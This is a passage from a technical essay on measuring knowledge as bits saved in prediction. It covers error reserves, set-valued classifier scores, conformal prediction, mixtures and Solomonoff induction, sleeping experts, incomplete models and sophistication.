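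The number of bits a program saves does not indicate how hard the program is to find. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can learn these programs in general, even if the learner sees the correct label for every symbol at every position. Their proof starts with N-bit strings, some of which belong to a hidden class, and adds one bit to each. The first N bits can be anything. The last bit may always be 1, but it may be 0 only if the first N bits belong to the class, so only the label for the last bit carries information about the class. A perfect program would save at most one bit per string of N + 1 bits, and none when both endings are possible. By contrast, a rule such as "the second bit is 1 and the fourth is 0" saves two bits on every string, and a learner who sees the labels can work it out from a single example.

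### Reserving probability for mistakes

Excluding a symbol is equivalent to giving it probability 0, so a single wrong exclusion makes the code length infinite, no matter how many bits the program had saved.

The usual way out is to reserve a small probability ε for the excluded symbols. The members of S share 1 − ε equally, and the k − |S| excluded symbols share ε. The saving is then

log2(k(1 − ε)/|S|) when the set is right, and

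log2(kε/(k − |S|)) when it is wrong.

Suppose the program outputs {1, 3} from the alphabet {0, 1, 2, 3} and reserves 1 percent of the probability for the other symbols. Each odd number then has a probability of 49.5 percent and each even number 0.5 percent. If the next symbol is odd, the saving is about 0.99 bits, compared with 1 bit if nothing were reserved. If it is even, encoding it takes 7.6 bits instead of 2, a loss of about 5.6. The program saves bits in the long run as long as it is wrong less than about 15 percent of the time.

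The best reserve equals the actual error rate. A program that is wrong 1 percent of the time and reserves 1 percent saves 0.92 bits per symbol on average. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time and still reserves 1 percent, the average drops to 0.32, and increasing the reserve to 10 percent raises it to 0.53. Nobody knows the error rate in advance, but it is a single number, and the program can estimate it from its past mistakes, which reduces the total saving by a few bits. A fixed reserve would be simpler, but it would give an advantage to programs whose error rate is close to that reserve.

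### Scores for cautious classifiers

Researchers in machine learning have a similar problem with classifiers, programs that sort photographs or documents into classes. When the right class is uncertain, it may be better for a classifier to return several classes than to guess one. A doctor, for instance, can work with a short list of possible diseases. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives one formula that covers most of the common scores. A set scores 0 if it omits the true class and g(s) if it includes it, where s is the number of classes in the set and g(s) falls as s grows.

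The simplest choice is g(s) = 1/s, but Mortier and colleagues show that it does not reward caution. Suppose there are a hundred classes, and ten of them have a probability of 10 percent each. A classifier that picks one of the ten scores 1 a tenth of the time, and a classifier that returns all ten always scores one tenth. Their average scores are the same, although the second answer represents the uncertainty more accurately. If g(s) were lower than 1/s for every set of more than one class, the best answer would always be a single class.

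A common alternative is

g(s) = d/s − g/s²

where the d and g on the right are two fixed numbers. Researchers call the setting d = 1.6, g = 0.6 "u65" and the setting d = 2.2, g = 1.2 "u80", after the score for a correct pair. Here is how they compare with bits saved on an alphabet of four symbols:

| Size of correct set | 1/s | u65 | u80 | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1 |
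| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0 |

Guessing between two equally likely symbols scores 0.5 on average, so naming both scores 0.15 more under u65 and 0.30 more under u80. If only two symbols are possible, a program maximizes its expected score by naming both whenever the likelier one has a probability below 65 percent under u65 or 80 percent under u80.

Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, write the family with a single parameter. Calling it θ, the score is

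g(s) = (θ + (1 − θ)/s)/s

and θ = 1.6 and θ = 2.2 give u65 and u80. For large sets, θ is roughly the factor by which a correct set outscores a random pick from it. Tran and colleagues prove that for θ between 1 and 3, raising it can add classes to the best set but never removes any. That is reassuring, since a more cautious user should not lose an option that a bolder one keeps. They also extend the score to cases where some wrong answers are better than others. A drone that misidentifies a leaf disease may still summon the right expert if it gets the plant right.

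How large the premium should be depends on the user. At θ = 1 the score is just 1/s, and above θ = 3 a correct pair would beat a correct single answer, which few users would want. To find a user's θ, *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) proposes showing the user two classifiers' answers on a handful of examples and asking which classifier is better. For example, one classifier might always name a single class and be right 80 percent of the time, while the other is right with a single class 65 percent of the time and with a pair another 20 percent. The two score the same at θ = 2, so the user's preference shows whether θ lies above or below 2, and the next question halves the remaining range.

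In tests on six datasets, each of the five rounds needed between 4 and 12 examples, or 32 to 42 in total. That seems tolerable, but the "user" in these tests was a preset value of θ, and Lopes de Souza and colleagues have not yet tried the procedure on people. They also mention that if the picture shows a car, a user may prefer a set of three vehicles to a set of a car and an animal, a preference that no score based on size alone can handle.

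A worse problem with these scores as measures of knowledge is that they reward the full set of symbols, which contains no information about the stream. With u80, the full set scores 0.48 when there are four symbols and would score 0.80 if there were two. This happens because every wrong answer scores 0, so a blind guess among k symbols scores 1/k on average, and the full set must score more than that for abstaining to be better than guessing. When predictions are scored in bits, a blind guess scores zero at best, so the full set can score zero.

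Scoring in bits also strongly rewards caution, without needing a parameter. In the example with a hundred classes, naming all ten likely ones saves 3.3 bits every time, while naming only one of them, with a suitable reserve of 90 percent, saves just 0.2 bits on average. Lopes de Souza and colleagues leave open whether a wrong set should always score zero. It probably shouldn't when the goal is to measure knowledge, because a program that confidently rules out the correct answer is worse than no program.

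### What a set cannot express

In a binary stream where 90 percent of the symbols are zeros, scattered at random, the only set that always contains the next symbol is {0, 1}, and predicting that set saves no bits. A forecast that gives 0 a probability of 90 percent saves about 0.53 bits per symbol, or about 530 bits over a thousand symbols. A strict version of Leong's measure would not count any of this as knowledge.

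Reserving some probability for errors solves the problem here. A program that outputs {0} and reserves 10 percent makes the same forecast and saves the same 0.53 bits. With more than two symbols, a reserve solves only part of the problem. Suppose a, b and c have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. The full forecast saves 0.43 bits per symbol. The best a set and a reserve can do is {a} with 30 percent, which gives b and c 15 percent each and saves 0.40 bits.

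The loss is larger if the reliability varies. If zeros make up 99 percent of the symbols at even positions and 81 percent at odd ones, a single reserve of 10 percent still saves 0.53 bits, but separate probabilities save 0.61. The program could output a different reserve at each position, but those reserves would effectively be probability forecasts.

Koppel's learner has the same limitation, since the native speaker's coin has to be fair. For such programs, Koppel proves that the algorithm will, with probability 1, eventually output the correct set at every position, though a set is less informative than probabilities. The proof requires a known time limit, and the exhaustive search makes the algorithm far too slow to be practical. Koppel thinks this kind of learning is clearly impossible if the program may give the next bit any probability, and leaves the case of a biased coin with a known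 bias as an open problem.

A set also makes fewer claims. Someone who knows only the grammar of a language has no basis for saying that "table" is more frequent than "old", and the set expresses that ignorance directly. A single probability forecast has to commit to some number. (A whole set of probability forecasts could express both partial knowledge and ignorance, though scoring it is more complicated.)

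### Sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction turns the output of almost any model into sets that contain the true outcome at a rate the user chooses in advance. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) describes the popular split version, which uses a trained model and some data set aside from training. Each candidate outcome gets a score for how badly it fits the model's prediction, such as one minus the probability the model gave it. If the set-aside data has 99 cases and the user wants a hit rate of 90 percent, the user calculates the score of the true outcome in each case and takes the 90th smallest score as a threshold. For a new case, the set contains every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

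If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 others, the score of its true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces large sets. A program that always outputs the full alphabet would meet any target, so researchers also compare the average size of the sets.

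Correia and colleagues connect both figures to information theory by pointing out that returning a set of candidates is list decoding, in which the receiver of a garbled message produces a short list of what the sender may have written. From this they derive an upper limit on the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the input is known. Apart from a small correction for the amount of set-aside data, their simplest limit for error rate α is the sum of three terms: the entropy of the error rate, 1 − α times the average of log2 |S| over right sets, and α times the average of log2(k − |S|) over wrong sets. For the odd numbers with 1 percent errors, this is 0.08 + 0.99 + 0.01, or 1.08 bits. The code with a 1 percent reserve has exactly the same average length, since it saves 0.92 of 2 bits. A conformal set with a known error rate can therefore be converted directly into bits saved. *Beyond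 Surface Statistics* (2026) cites the same limit as a reason to treat set size as a formal measure of inefficiency.

A hit rate is not evidence of knowledge unless the set sizes are also given. On a stream of fair coin tosses, a program that outputs {0, 1} four times out of five and guesses a single symbol the fifth time will be right 90 percent of the time without having learned anything. A guaranteed hit rate matters more to someone who has to act on a set and wants the action with the best worst-case outcome across the symbols in it. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) analyses this use.

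The bigger difficulty is that the guarantee requires observations "of the same kind". Formally, they must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent tosses of one coin are exchangeable, but the example stream is not, because its a's come at every third position and shuffling would destroy the pattern. Streams whose statistics drift over time are not exchangeable either, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes, and this has prompted much recent work on sequential data.

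Some of that work shows that mild violations do limited harm. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves that, for independent observations, the hit rate stays nearly the same if most of the past distributions are close to the current one. In *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) allow neighbouring observations to depend on each other and derive limits on how far the hit rate can be from its target. They also study chance fluctuations in the observed rate. When the dependence reaches very far back, these may no longer follow a bell curve, so an observer can't use the usual margins of error to tell whether a run of misses is bad luck or a failure of the method.

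Even on well-behaved data, the ordinary guarantee assumes that the analyst fixed the amount of data beforehand. But someone watching a stream may want to stop and check whenever the results look interesting. *Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) constructs sets whose expected hit rate holds at any time the analyst picks, even if the choice depends on the data.

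*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) proves that no method that forecasts a number with bounded sets can handle arbitrary changes at every step. The program must choose its set before the observation arrives, and a sudden shift can move the observation so far that the set almost certainly misses it. With a finite alphabet, a program can always output the set of all symbols, which never misses but saves no bits.

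What remains possible is a guarantee about averages. Fang builds on adaptive conformal inference, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It replaces the fixed target error rate α with a working level α_t and corrects it after each observation:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − Z_t)

Here Z_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ controls the size of the corrections. With a target of α = 10 percent and γ = 0.02, each miss lowers the working level by 1.8 percentage points, which makes the next set larger or leaves it unchanged. Each hit raises the level by 0.2 points. For any stream, the share of misses after t steps is at most α + (α + γ)/(γt), which is 10.6 percent after 1,000 steps.

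That is a limit on the misses that actually occurred. Fang wants to limit the underlying probability of a miss, since a program can be lucky for a while. The new method adds a safety margin to the count of past misses and holds back a further buffer, which makes the sets larger. With high probability, this keeps the average chance of a miss since the start below the target at all times. But a long average can hide a recent failure, because a single miss hardly affects an average over months, while it dominates one over a week. Fang therefore also gives a guarantee for a moving window of recent observations. The increase in set size disappears if the window grows fast enough, but not if its length stays fixed.

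The same problem affects the reserve in a measure of bits saved. A program that has been right 99 percent of the time may reasonably reserve 1 percent for errors. If the stream then changes and the program outputs {1, 3} before each of twenty even numbers in a row, it loses about 113 bits, more than it had saved over the previous 120 symbols. It could avoid most of that loss by raising the reserve after the first few misses, but not the 5.6 bits lost on the first miss.

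## Combining programs that each predict part of the stream

A textbook usually contains more than one predictive program, and the simplest score for the whole book is the sum of the bits that its programs save. That sum can be too high or too low. Suppose each symbol is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and so takes 2 bits. A correct prediction of "odd" saves 1 bit and a correct prediction of "not 0" saves 0.415, but together they save only 1 bit, because it still takes a bit to tell 1 from 3. Programs that output {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3} also save 0.415 bits and 1 bit, but together they save 2, because 0 is the only symbol in both sets.

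| Two correct sets | Sum of savings | Symbols in both | Joint saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} | 1.415 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3} | 1.415 | 0 | 2 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Since the first two pairs have the same individual savings, no formula that uses only the separate scores can give the right total for both. The measure has to score the collection as a whole. If the programs are never wrong, it can score the set of symbols that all of them allow at each position. Leong's comment under Flint's post mentions overlap, but not the opposite case, where programs save more together than the sum of their separate savings.

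With joint scoring, a single program no longer has a fixed score, because its contribution depends on which programs are counted before it. If "odd" is counted first, it contributes 1 bit and "not 0" adds nothing. If "not 0" is counted first, it contributes 0.415 bits and "odd" adds the remaining 0.585. Averaging over both orders gives "odd" about 0.79 bits and "not 0" about 0.21. But if the collection contained a second copy of "odd", averaging over all orders would reduce "not 0" to 0.14, although the copy adds no information. The total is enough to answer Flint's question about what an object knows.

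Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, study the same effect in decisions. A barometer reading is worth less to a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella who has already looked at the clouds, so the two are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because neither is much help in predicting rain alone, but rain is likely when they are close together. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, no signals are substitutes in every decision problem, so how much two pieces of information overlap depends on what one wants to predict or decide.

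Whether programs are substitutes or complements also matters when only a few fit on a small tablet. Chen and Waggoner show that if the programs are substitutes, an efficient method can find a selection at least 63 percent as valuable as the best one. No efficient method can guarantee any share of the best value for complements, because a program may look worthless until it is combined with the right other program.

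### Averaging forecasts

Keeping only the symbols that every program allows fails as soon as one program is wrong. If one outputs {0, 1} and another {2, 3}, nothing is left. A mixture avoids this by averaging probability forecasts. Ryabko (2019), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, writes it as

ρ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

where μₖ(x) is the probability that the kth program gives to the stream x, and the weights wₖ are positive and add up to 1. To forecast the next symbol, the mixture averages the programs' forecasts after multiplying each weight by the probability that the program gave to the symbols so far. Programs that have forecast well therefore gain influence.

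A mixture never does much worse than any one of its programs. Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth give a short proof in *Putting Bayes to sleep*. The mixture's probability ρ(x) is a sum of positive terms, one of which is wₖμₖ(x), so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's code length exceeds the kth program's by at most −log2 wₖ bits. If a program of L bits has weight 2^−L, the excess is at most L bits. This property, known as dominance, requires no assumption about where the stream comes from.

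Suppose a mixture gives a weight of 2^−60 to the 60-bit rule about a from the example stream, and nearly all the rest to the baseline that treats the three symbols alike. The mixture forecasts like the baseline at first, but the rule soon gains most of the weight, and encoding all 3,000 symbols takes at most 2,060 bits. That is no longer than the two-part code, without anyone having to choose the rule first.

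Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture of this kind over all programs for a universal machine. It gives a string x the probability M(x), the sum of 2^−length over all programs whose output begins with x. On any stream, its total code length is at most that of any forecaster in its class plus about the length of the forecaster's program. Solomonoff also proved that if the stream comes from a computable probability distribution, the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

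Averaging two programs' predictions does not by itself combine their information. If one program spreads its probability evenly over {0, 1, 2}, another does so over {0, 3}, and they have equal weights, the mixture gives 0 a probability of 5/12. That saves 0.74 bits, less than the second program saves alone. If 0 keeps appearing, the weight shifts to the second program and the saving approaches 1 bit, but never the 2 bits that combining their information would save. Solomonoff's predictor does approach 2 bits, because its class also contains a program that runs both of the others and keeps only the symbols they have in common. Learning to rely on that program takes extra bits, roughly as many as the combined length of the other two.

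Multiplying the two forecasts and rescaling the result would put all the probability on 0 at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites work by Babichenko and Garber on forecasters who each hold part of the evidence. Under the assumptions of that work, the best combination is a generalised form of this multiplication, and one can often learn it from experience. But multiplication counts shared evidence twice. For example, if two copies of a program each give b a probability of 60 percent, multiplying their forecasts would raise it to 69 percent.

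### A pattern that Solomonoff's predictor does not fully learn

Dominance compares the mixture with programs that forecast every symbol, so it doesn't cover programs that predict only some of them. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider a binary stream in which each even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. Their practical example is a stream that alternates between pictures of characters and the correct labels. A simple rule may predict each label from its picture even if no computable process chooses the pictures.

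One could complete the rule by adding coin tosses for the odd bits. If the completed program takes 40 bits, the predictor's total code length is at most about 40 bits longer than the program's. But the bound covers only the total, so if the predictor saves 300 bits on the odd positions compared with coin tosses, it can waste 340 on the even ones.

Lattimore and colleagues construct a stream on which the ordinary predictor keeps losing bits at even positions. They use the fact that M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few bits and then halt or run forever without printing more. These programs add to M's probability for the bits they have printed, but not for any next bit.

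The construction starts with an empty string z and a number n. A program calculates better and better lower estimates of M. Whenever the estimate for one of the two continuations of z exceeds 2^−n, the program appends the other bit. Each step removes more than 2^−n from the probability of z, so the program can append only finitely many bits. In the end neither continuation has a probability above 2^−n. But z remains fairly probable, because a short program that contains only n and the procedure prints it. That program then searches forever without printing another bit, so it adds no probability to either continuation.

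For n = 30, describing n takes about 10 bits. Ignoring constants, z has probability at least 2^−10 and its two continuations together have probability at most 2^−29, so under M the chance that another bit follows z is at most about one in 500,000. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite stream, choosing each new n large enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it. They then write every bit of this stream twice. A program that stalls after some bit of the original stream can easily be modified to stall between the two copies of that bit. M's probability for the correct bit therefore stays below 1 by at least a fixed margin at infinitely many even positions.

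Despite this failure, anyone who bets on the bit to which M gives the higher probability is eventually always right about the even bits. The correct bit's probability stays above some positive constant, while the wrong bit's becomes negligible. But M assigns some probability to neither bit, which makes the code longer. The normalised predictor, which Solomonoff also proposed, divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum at each step. Lattimore and colleagues prove that its forecasts converge to certainty on the even bits of every such stream, and on the bits predicted by any other computable rule that is always right when it makes a prediction. This surprised them because they knew of no earlier result about prediction that depended on normalisation.

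The proof needs the rule to be total, meaning that its program always finishes with either a prediction or an explicit "no prediction". Every program whose output contradicts the rule somewhere is cut off right after the first contradiction, so it prints one finite string and stops, like the programs in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. The probability of the true history followed by the wrong bit is then at most a constant times 2^−K of that string, and correcting the last bit changes K by at most a constant. A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky, unpublished at the time, implies that this 2^−K becomes negligible compared with M's probability for the true history, so the wrong bit's share goes to zero.

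Finding the first contradiction requires knowing the rule's answer at every earlier position. If the rule could abstain by running forever, the search could get stuck on an abstention. Lattimore and colleagues can relax the requirement slightly, because the rule only needs to finish on every beginning of the actual stream.

This still excludes some rules that are never wrong. Suppose the nth bit is 1 if the nth computer program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A rule can run that program and output 1 once it halts, but no program can always determine whether the rule will abstain, because that would solve the halting problem. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for such rules, but leave the question open. They also leave open how fast the normalised predictor converges, so the theorem does not limit how many bits it predicts poorly along the way.

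### Forecasters that sleep

Machine learning researchers had already found a way to combine forecasters that sometimes abstain. Freund, Schapire and colleagues call these forecasters specialists in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, and describe a specialist as awake when it makes a prediction and asleep otherwise. In their example, a program sorts news articles into topics such as politics, sport and weather. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 words, and each word has a specialist that wakes up only for articles containing that word.

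Their method takes a weighted average of the forecasts of the specialists that are awake, then updates only those specialists' weights, keeping their total the same. Suppose A and B are awake with weights of 0.2 and 0.3, and C is asleep with a weight of 0.5. If A gives the next bit a 90 percent chance of being 1 and B gives it 40 percent, the combined forecast is (0.18 + 0.12)/0.5, or 60 percent. If the bit is 1, A's weight rises to 0.3, B's falls to 0.2, and C's stays at 0.5.

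Koolen and colleagues explain why this works, using an idea they credit to *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009). One pretends that every sleeper makes the same forecast as the whole group. This sounds circular, because the group's forecast includes the sleepers, but the equation has exactly one solution, the average of those awake. In the example, C's imaginary forecast is 60 percent, and the average over all three is also 60 percent. Every specialist then forecasts the whole stream, and the dominance argument applies. While a specialist sleeps, its code length is the same as the group's, so those positions cancel. What remains is a bound on the positions where it is awake:

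group's code length − specialist's code length ≤ −log2 w

where w is the specialist's initial weight. If a 40-bit rule for the repeated bits has weight 2^−40, all the even bits together take at most 40 bits, however long the stream and whatever the odd bits are. The group's forecast can give the correct even bit a probability below 90 percent at most 263 times, since each time costs at least 0.152 bits.

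*Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* proves a similar guarantee for other scores, including squared error. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) calls the imaginary forecast the "abstention trick" and uses it when new experts keep joining. This setting includes an object that acquires a program halfway through the stream, because the program can be treated as asleep until then.

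Sleeping also helps when different programs predict well at different times. Suppose a stream has 20 segments, and for each segment, one of 1,000 programs predicts well. Naming a program for each segment takes 20 × log2 1,000, or about 199 bits. If the same three programs cover all the segments, it takes about 27 bits to name the three and 32 to specify which one applies to each segment. The ideal mixture for this case is intractable to compute, but Koolen and colleagues come close to it by letting each program sleep through the segments that don't suit it. Their method uses about twice as many bits for each change of segment, because one program has to fall asleep and another has to wake up.

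So the repeated bits are not a problem for a finite list of programs. The method is harder to apply to Solomonoff's predictor, M, because a specialist that uses the group's forecast while asleep must be able to compute that forecast, and no program can compute M's.

### Incomplete models

A program can also predict only some features of a symbol. The program that outputs "odd" makes a prediction at every step but doesn't predict whether the symbol is 1 or 3. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, represents such knowledge by a convex set of probability distributions over streams, meaning that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. For "the next observation is odd", the set contains every distribution that gives 0 and 2 zero probability, including one that always produces 1 and one that produces 1 or 3 with equal probability. For the repeated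 bits, it contains every distribution in which each even-numbered bit equals the one before it.

Another of Kosoy's examples can't be expressed with sets of symbols. At every step, each of the symbols 0, 1 and 2 has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever came before. This describes any process seen through a faulty sensor that replaces 30 percent of the readings with uniformly random ones. All three symbols remain possible, so a set-valued program would have nothing to output, but the model still rules out any forecast that gives a symbol a probability above 80 percent.

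Mixing over every distribution in such a set is unreliable. There can be too many to list, and Ryabko shows that for some large classes every mixture keeps falling behind the best member by a fixed amount per symbol, even though another predictor does not. Kosoy uses a betting market instead. Each incomplete model has gamblers who profit on average if the model is correct and the forecast violates it. For example, if the model predicts an odd number and the forecast gives even numbers a 20 percent probability, a gambler can pay 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 when the next number is odd. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit, which limits what each can win. If the forecasts kept violating a correct model, that model's gamblers would win more than this limit allows.

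Kosoy proves that for any list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true distribution satisfies. This holds even if an adversary chooses the true distribution from within the model in response to the forecasts. When several models hold at once, the forecast must approach all of them. For example, if one allows only {0, 1, 2} as the next symbol and another allows only {0, 3}, the forecast must move nearly all its probability to 0. This combines the information from both programs, which averaging their predictions would not do.

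Kosoy points out that the repeated bits are a case of sleeping experts if one only wants to predict the next observation, while "odd" is an expert on a property of the observation. The proof shows that a suitable forecaster exists but gives no convergence rate or practical way to compute it.

### A bound in bits

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026), a fellowship project, obtains a rate for incomplete models by letting programs consult a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle on its own. An ordinary oracle does not help, because programs that use it still cannot compute the best mixture of such programs. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A program could ask this about itself and then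 do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such borderline questions at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time.

With this oracle, the class of forecasters contains one, ξ, that dominates all the others and whose forecasts they can use. Kusum considers models that give a lower bound l and an upper bound u for the probability that the next bit is 1. Both bounds may depend on the history, and a program must be able to compute them. Where the model has nothing to say, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at position t to the permitted interval, or zero if the forecast lies inside it. For every distribution that respects the bounds,

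2 · E[Σ dₜ²] ≤ (K(l, u) + C) ln 2

where E is the average under that distribution, K(l, u) is the length in bits of the shortest program for both bounds, and C is a constant that does not depend on the model.

The proof compares ξ with a corrected copy that makes the same forecasts, except that it replaces any forecast outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Describing the copy takes only the two bounds and a fixed procedure, so by dominance its code length can be at most K(l, u) + C bits shorter than ξ's. But each correction moves the forecast closer to the truth, and a correction of size dₜ saves at least 2dₜ²/ln 2 bits on average. For example, if the interval is 0.6 to 0.8 and ξ's forecast is 0.5, the copy uses 0.6. This saves an average of 0.087 bits if the true probability is 0.7, and 0.029 bits in the worst case, when it is 0.6. Since the total saving is limited, large corrections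 must eventually stop.

Suppose K(l, u) + C is 100 bits. Each violation larger than 0.1 adds at least 0.0289 bits to the code length on average, so one should expect at most about 3,500 of them, even on an infinite stream. For violations larger than 0.01, the limit rises to about 350,000. The limit is tighter when the rule fixes a bit with certainty. Giving the correct bit a probability below 90 percent then adds at least 0.152 bits to the code length, so this can happen at most about 660 times. The 100 bits is only an illustration, because nobody has calculated C, which could easily be larger than K(l, u) for a short rule.

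Kusum extends the theorem from the next bit to events that involve several bits, which makes it possible to combine programs like {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3}. If the four symbols are written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the first program excludes 11 and the second excludes 01 and 10. If both are correct, ξ's probability for the pairs that each program allows approaches 1, so its probability for 00 does too. The forecast eventually saves nearly all of the 2 bits, although neither program excludes a 1 as the first bit.

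The theorem also covers rules that give only a probability. If a rule correctly gives every third bit a 70 percent chance of being 1, ξ's forecasts at those positions converge to 70 percent with probability 1, whatever the other bits are. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether their normalised predictor also learns such rules. Kusum's result does not settle that, because the corrected copy, which has to use the predictor's own forecasts, must also belong to the class, and without the reflective oracle it might not.

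## Telling structure from noise and from stored data

When Leong first suggested Kolmogorov complexity as a measure, Flint objected that a random string and a description of the fundamental laws of physics both have high complexity. Only the description gives its reader power over the environment, and Flint asked what distinguishes the two.

You can't tell structure from noise by complexity alone. Suppose you have two strings of 10,000 bits. One records 10,000 coin tosses, and the other is a physics textbook in a code so compact that no program could shorten it further. Both strings have a complexity of about 10,000 bits.

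A predictive score separates the textbook from the tosses. Once decoded, the textbook saves bits on a stream of physical events, while the tosses save none on an unrelated stream, except by luck. The score is also right in a harder case, the key to an encrypted radio channel. The key may be 256 random bits, but it gives its owner power and makes intercepted messages far more predictable.

This answers Flint only in part, because a recording of a stream also "predicts" it. The measure still has to distinguish a rule from a stored copy of the data. Several older measures are meant to do this by splitting a description into structure and noise.

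### The structure function and sophistication

In the 1970s, Kolmogorov proposed to describe a string x by naming a finite set S that contains it and then picking x out of the set. Naming the set takes K(S) bits, and picking out x takes at most log2 |S| more, where |S| is the number of strings in the set. The structure function shows how small the second part can be if the first may take up to a bits:

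h(a) = min { log2 |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ a }

Let x be the first 3,000 symbols of the example stream. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe the set of all strings of that length, and 60 bits to describe the set of those with an a at every third position.

| Bits for the set (a) | Best available set | Bits to pick out x |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | All strings of 3,000 symbols | 4,755 |
| 60 | Those with an a at every third position | 2,000 |
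| 1,060 | Those that also match the first 1,000 tosses | 1,000 |
| 2,060 | The stream alone | 0 |

Lengthening the first part from 20 to 60 bits shortens the second part by 2,755 bits. After that, each extra bit saves only one, because it copies the result of a coin toss. The first 60 bits therefore describe the structure, and any bits added after them describe noise.

Sophistication, which Koppel introduced in 1988, is the length of the structural part. In a simple version, it is the complexity of the simplest set S of which x is a typical member. x is typical if no program much shorter than log2 |S| bits can pick it out of S. The example stream has a sophistication of about 60 bits. A string of coin tosses has very low sophistication because it is typical of a simple set, the set of all strings of its length. "abc" repeated a thousand times also has very low sophistication, because a short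 program describes it completely.

This fails on the two tablets, although it looks like what Flint asked for. A textbook that no program can shorten is a typical 10,000-bit string, so it scores as low as the coin tosses. We have to apply the split to the observations that the textbook is about. Sophistication therefore measures how much structure a stream has, but someone still has to work out which objects contain that structure.

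Sophistication itself also has problems, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Strings with high sophistication exist, but nobody can identify one. A theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that any given system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, and cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. The same limit applies to sophistication.

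The other problem is that the definition allows unlimited computing time, which makes many complicated things count as simple. A blog commentary on the paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, gives the example of all theorems that the proof-checking program Lean accepts. They seem full of structure, but a short program can generate them by checking every possible text and keeping those that pass. The program would take far too long to be useful to a mathematician.

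### What the past says about the future

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning*, separate useful from useless data by measuring predictive information, the mutual information between a stream's past and its future. This is zero for fair coin tosses, however many tosses the past contains. For a stream that repeats "abc", it is log2 3, or 1.585 bits, if the observer starts watching at a random moment. One symbol then reveals the position in the cycle, which determines every later symbol. A cycle of k different symbols gives log2 k bits.

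The example stream also has 1.585 bits of predictive information if the observer knows its rule but joins at a random moment. A recording of 3,000 symbols then holds about 2,002 bits, but nearly all of them are old coin tosses, so very little of the recording counts as predictive information.

But it gives none for the rule about a, because the calculation assumes that the observer already knows the stream's statistics. Learning adds to the measure only if those statistics are uncertain. For a coin of unknown bias, the predictive information grows by about half a bit each time the number of past tosses doubles. The extra code length needed to learn one adjustable number in a sequential code grows at the same rate. Like sophistication, the measure doesn't include the work of extracting the information.

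### Information that takes effort to use

In an exchange with a reader, Flint compared a chemistry textbook, the journal papers from which one could work out its contents, the raw data behind the papers, and the apparatus and materials that produced the data. One can answer more yes-or-no questions with each than with the one before, because someone with the apparatus can repeat the experiments and do new ones. But each also requires more effort. The reader had suggested counting only the questions that one can answer within a fixed amount of effort, and Flint agreed. In an hour, one could probably answer far more questions with the textbook than with any of the others. Another participant described knowledge as computation that somebody has already done and stored.

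An extreme case from the comments under Flint's first post is a computer that records only a cryptographic hash of everything it observes, a scrambled summary that no known method can feasibly reverse. The computer's memory shares a great deal of information with its surroundings, but nobody can act on that information.

Xu and colleagues made effort part of the definition in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020). They fix a class V of predictors that the observer can afford to run. The usable information that X provides about Y is

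I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the average code length of Y under the best predictor in V that sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

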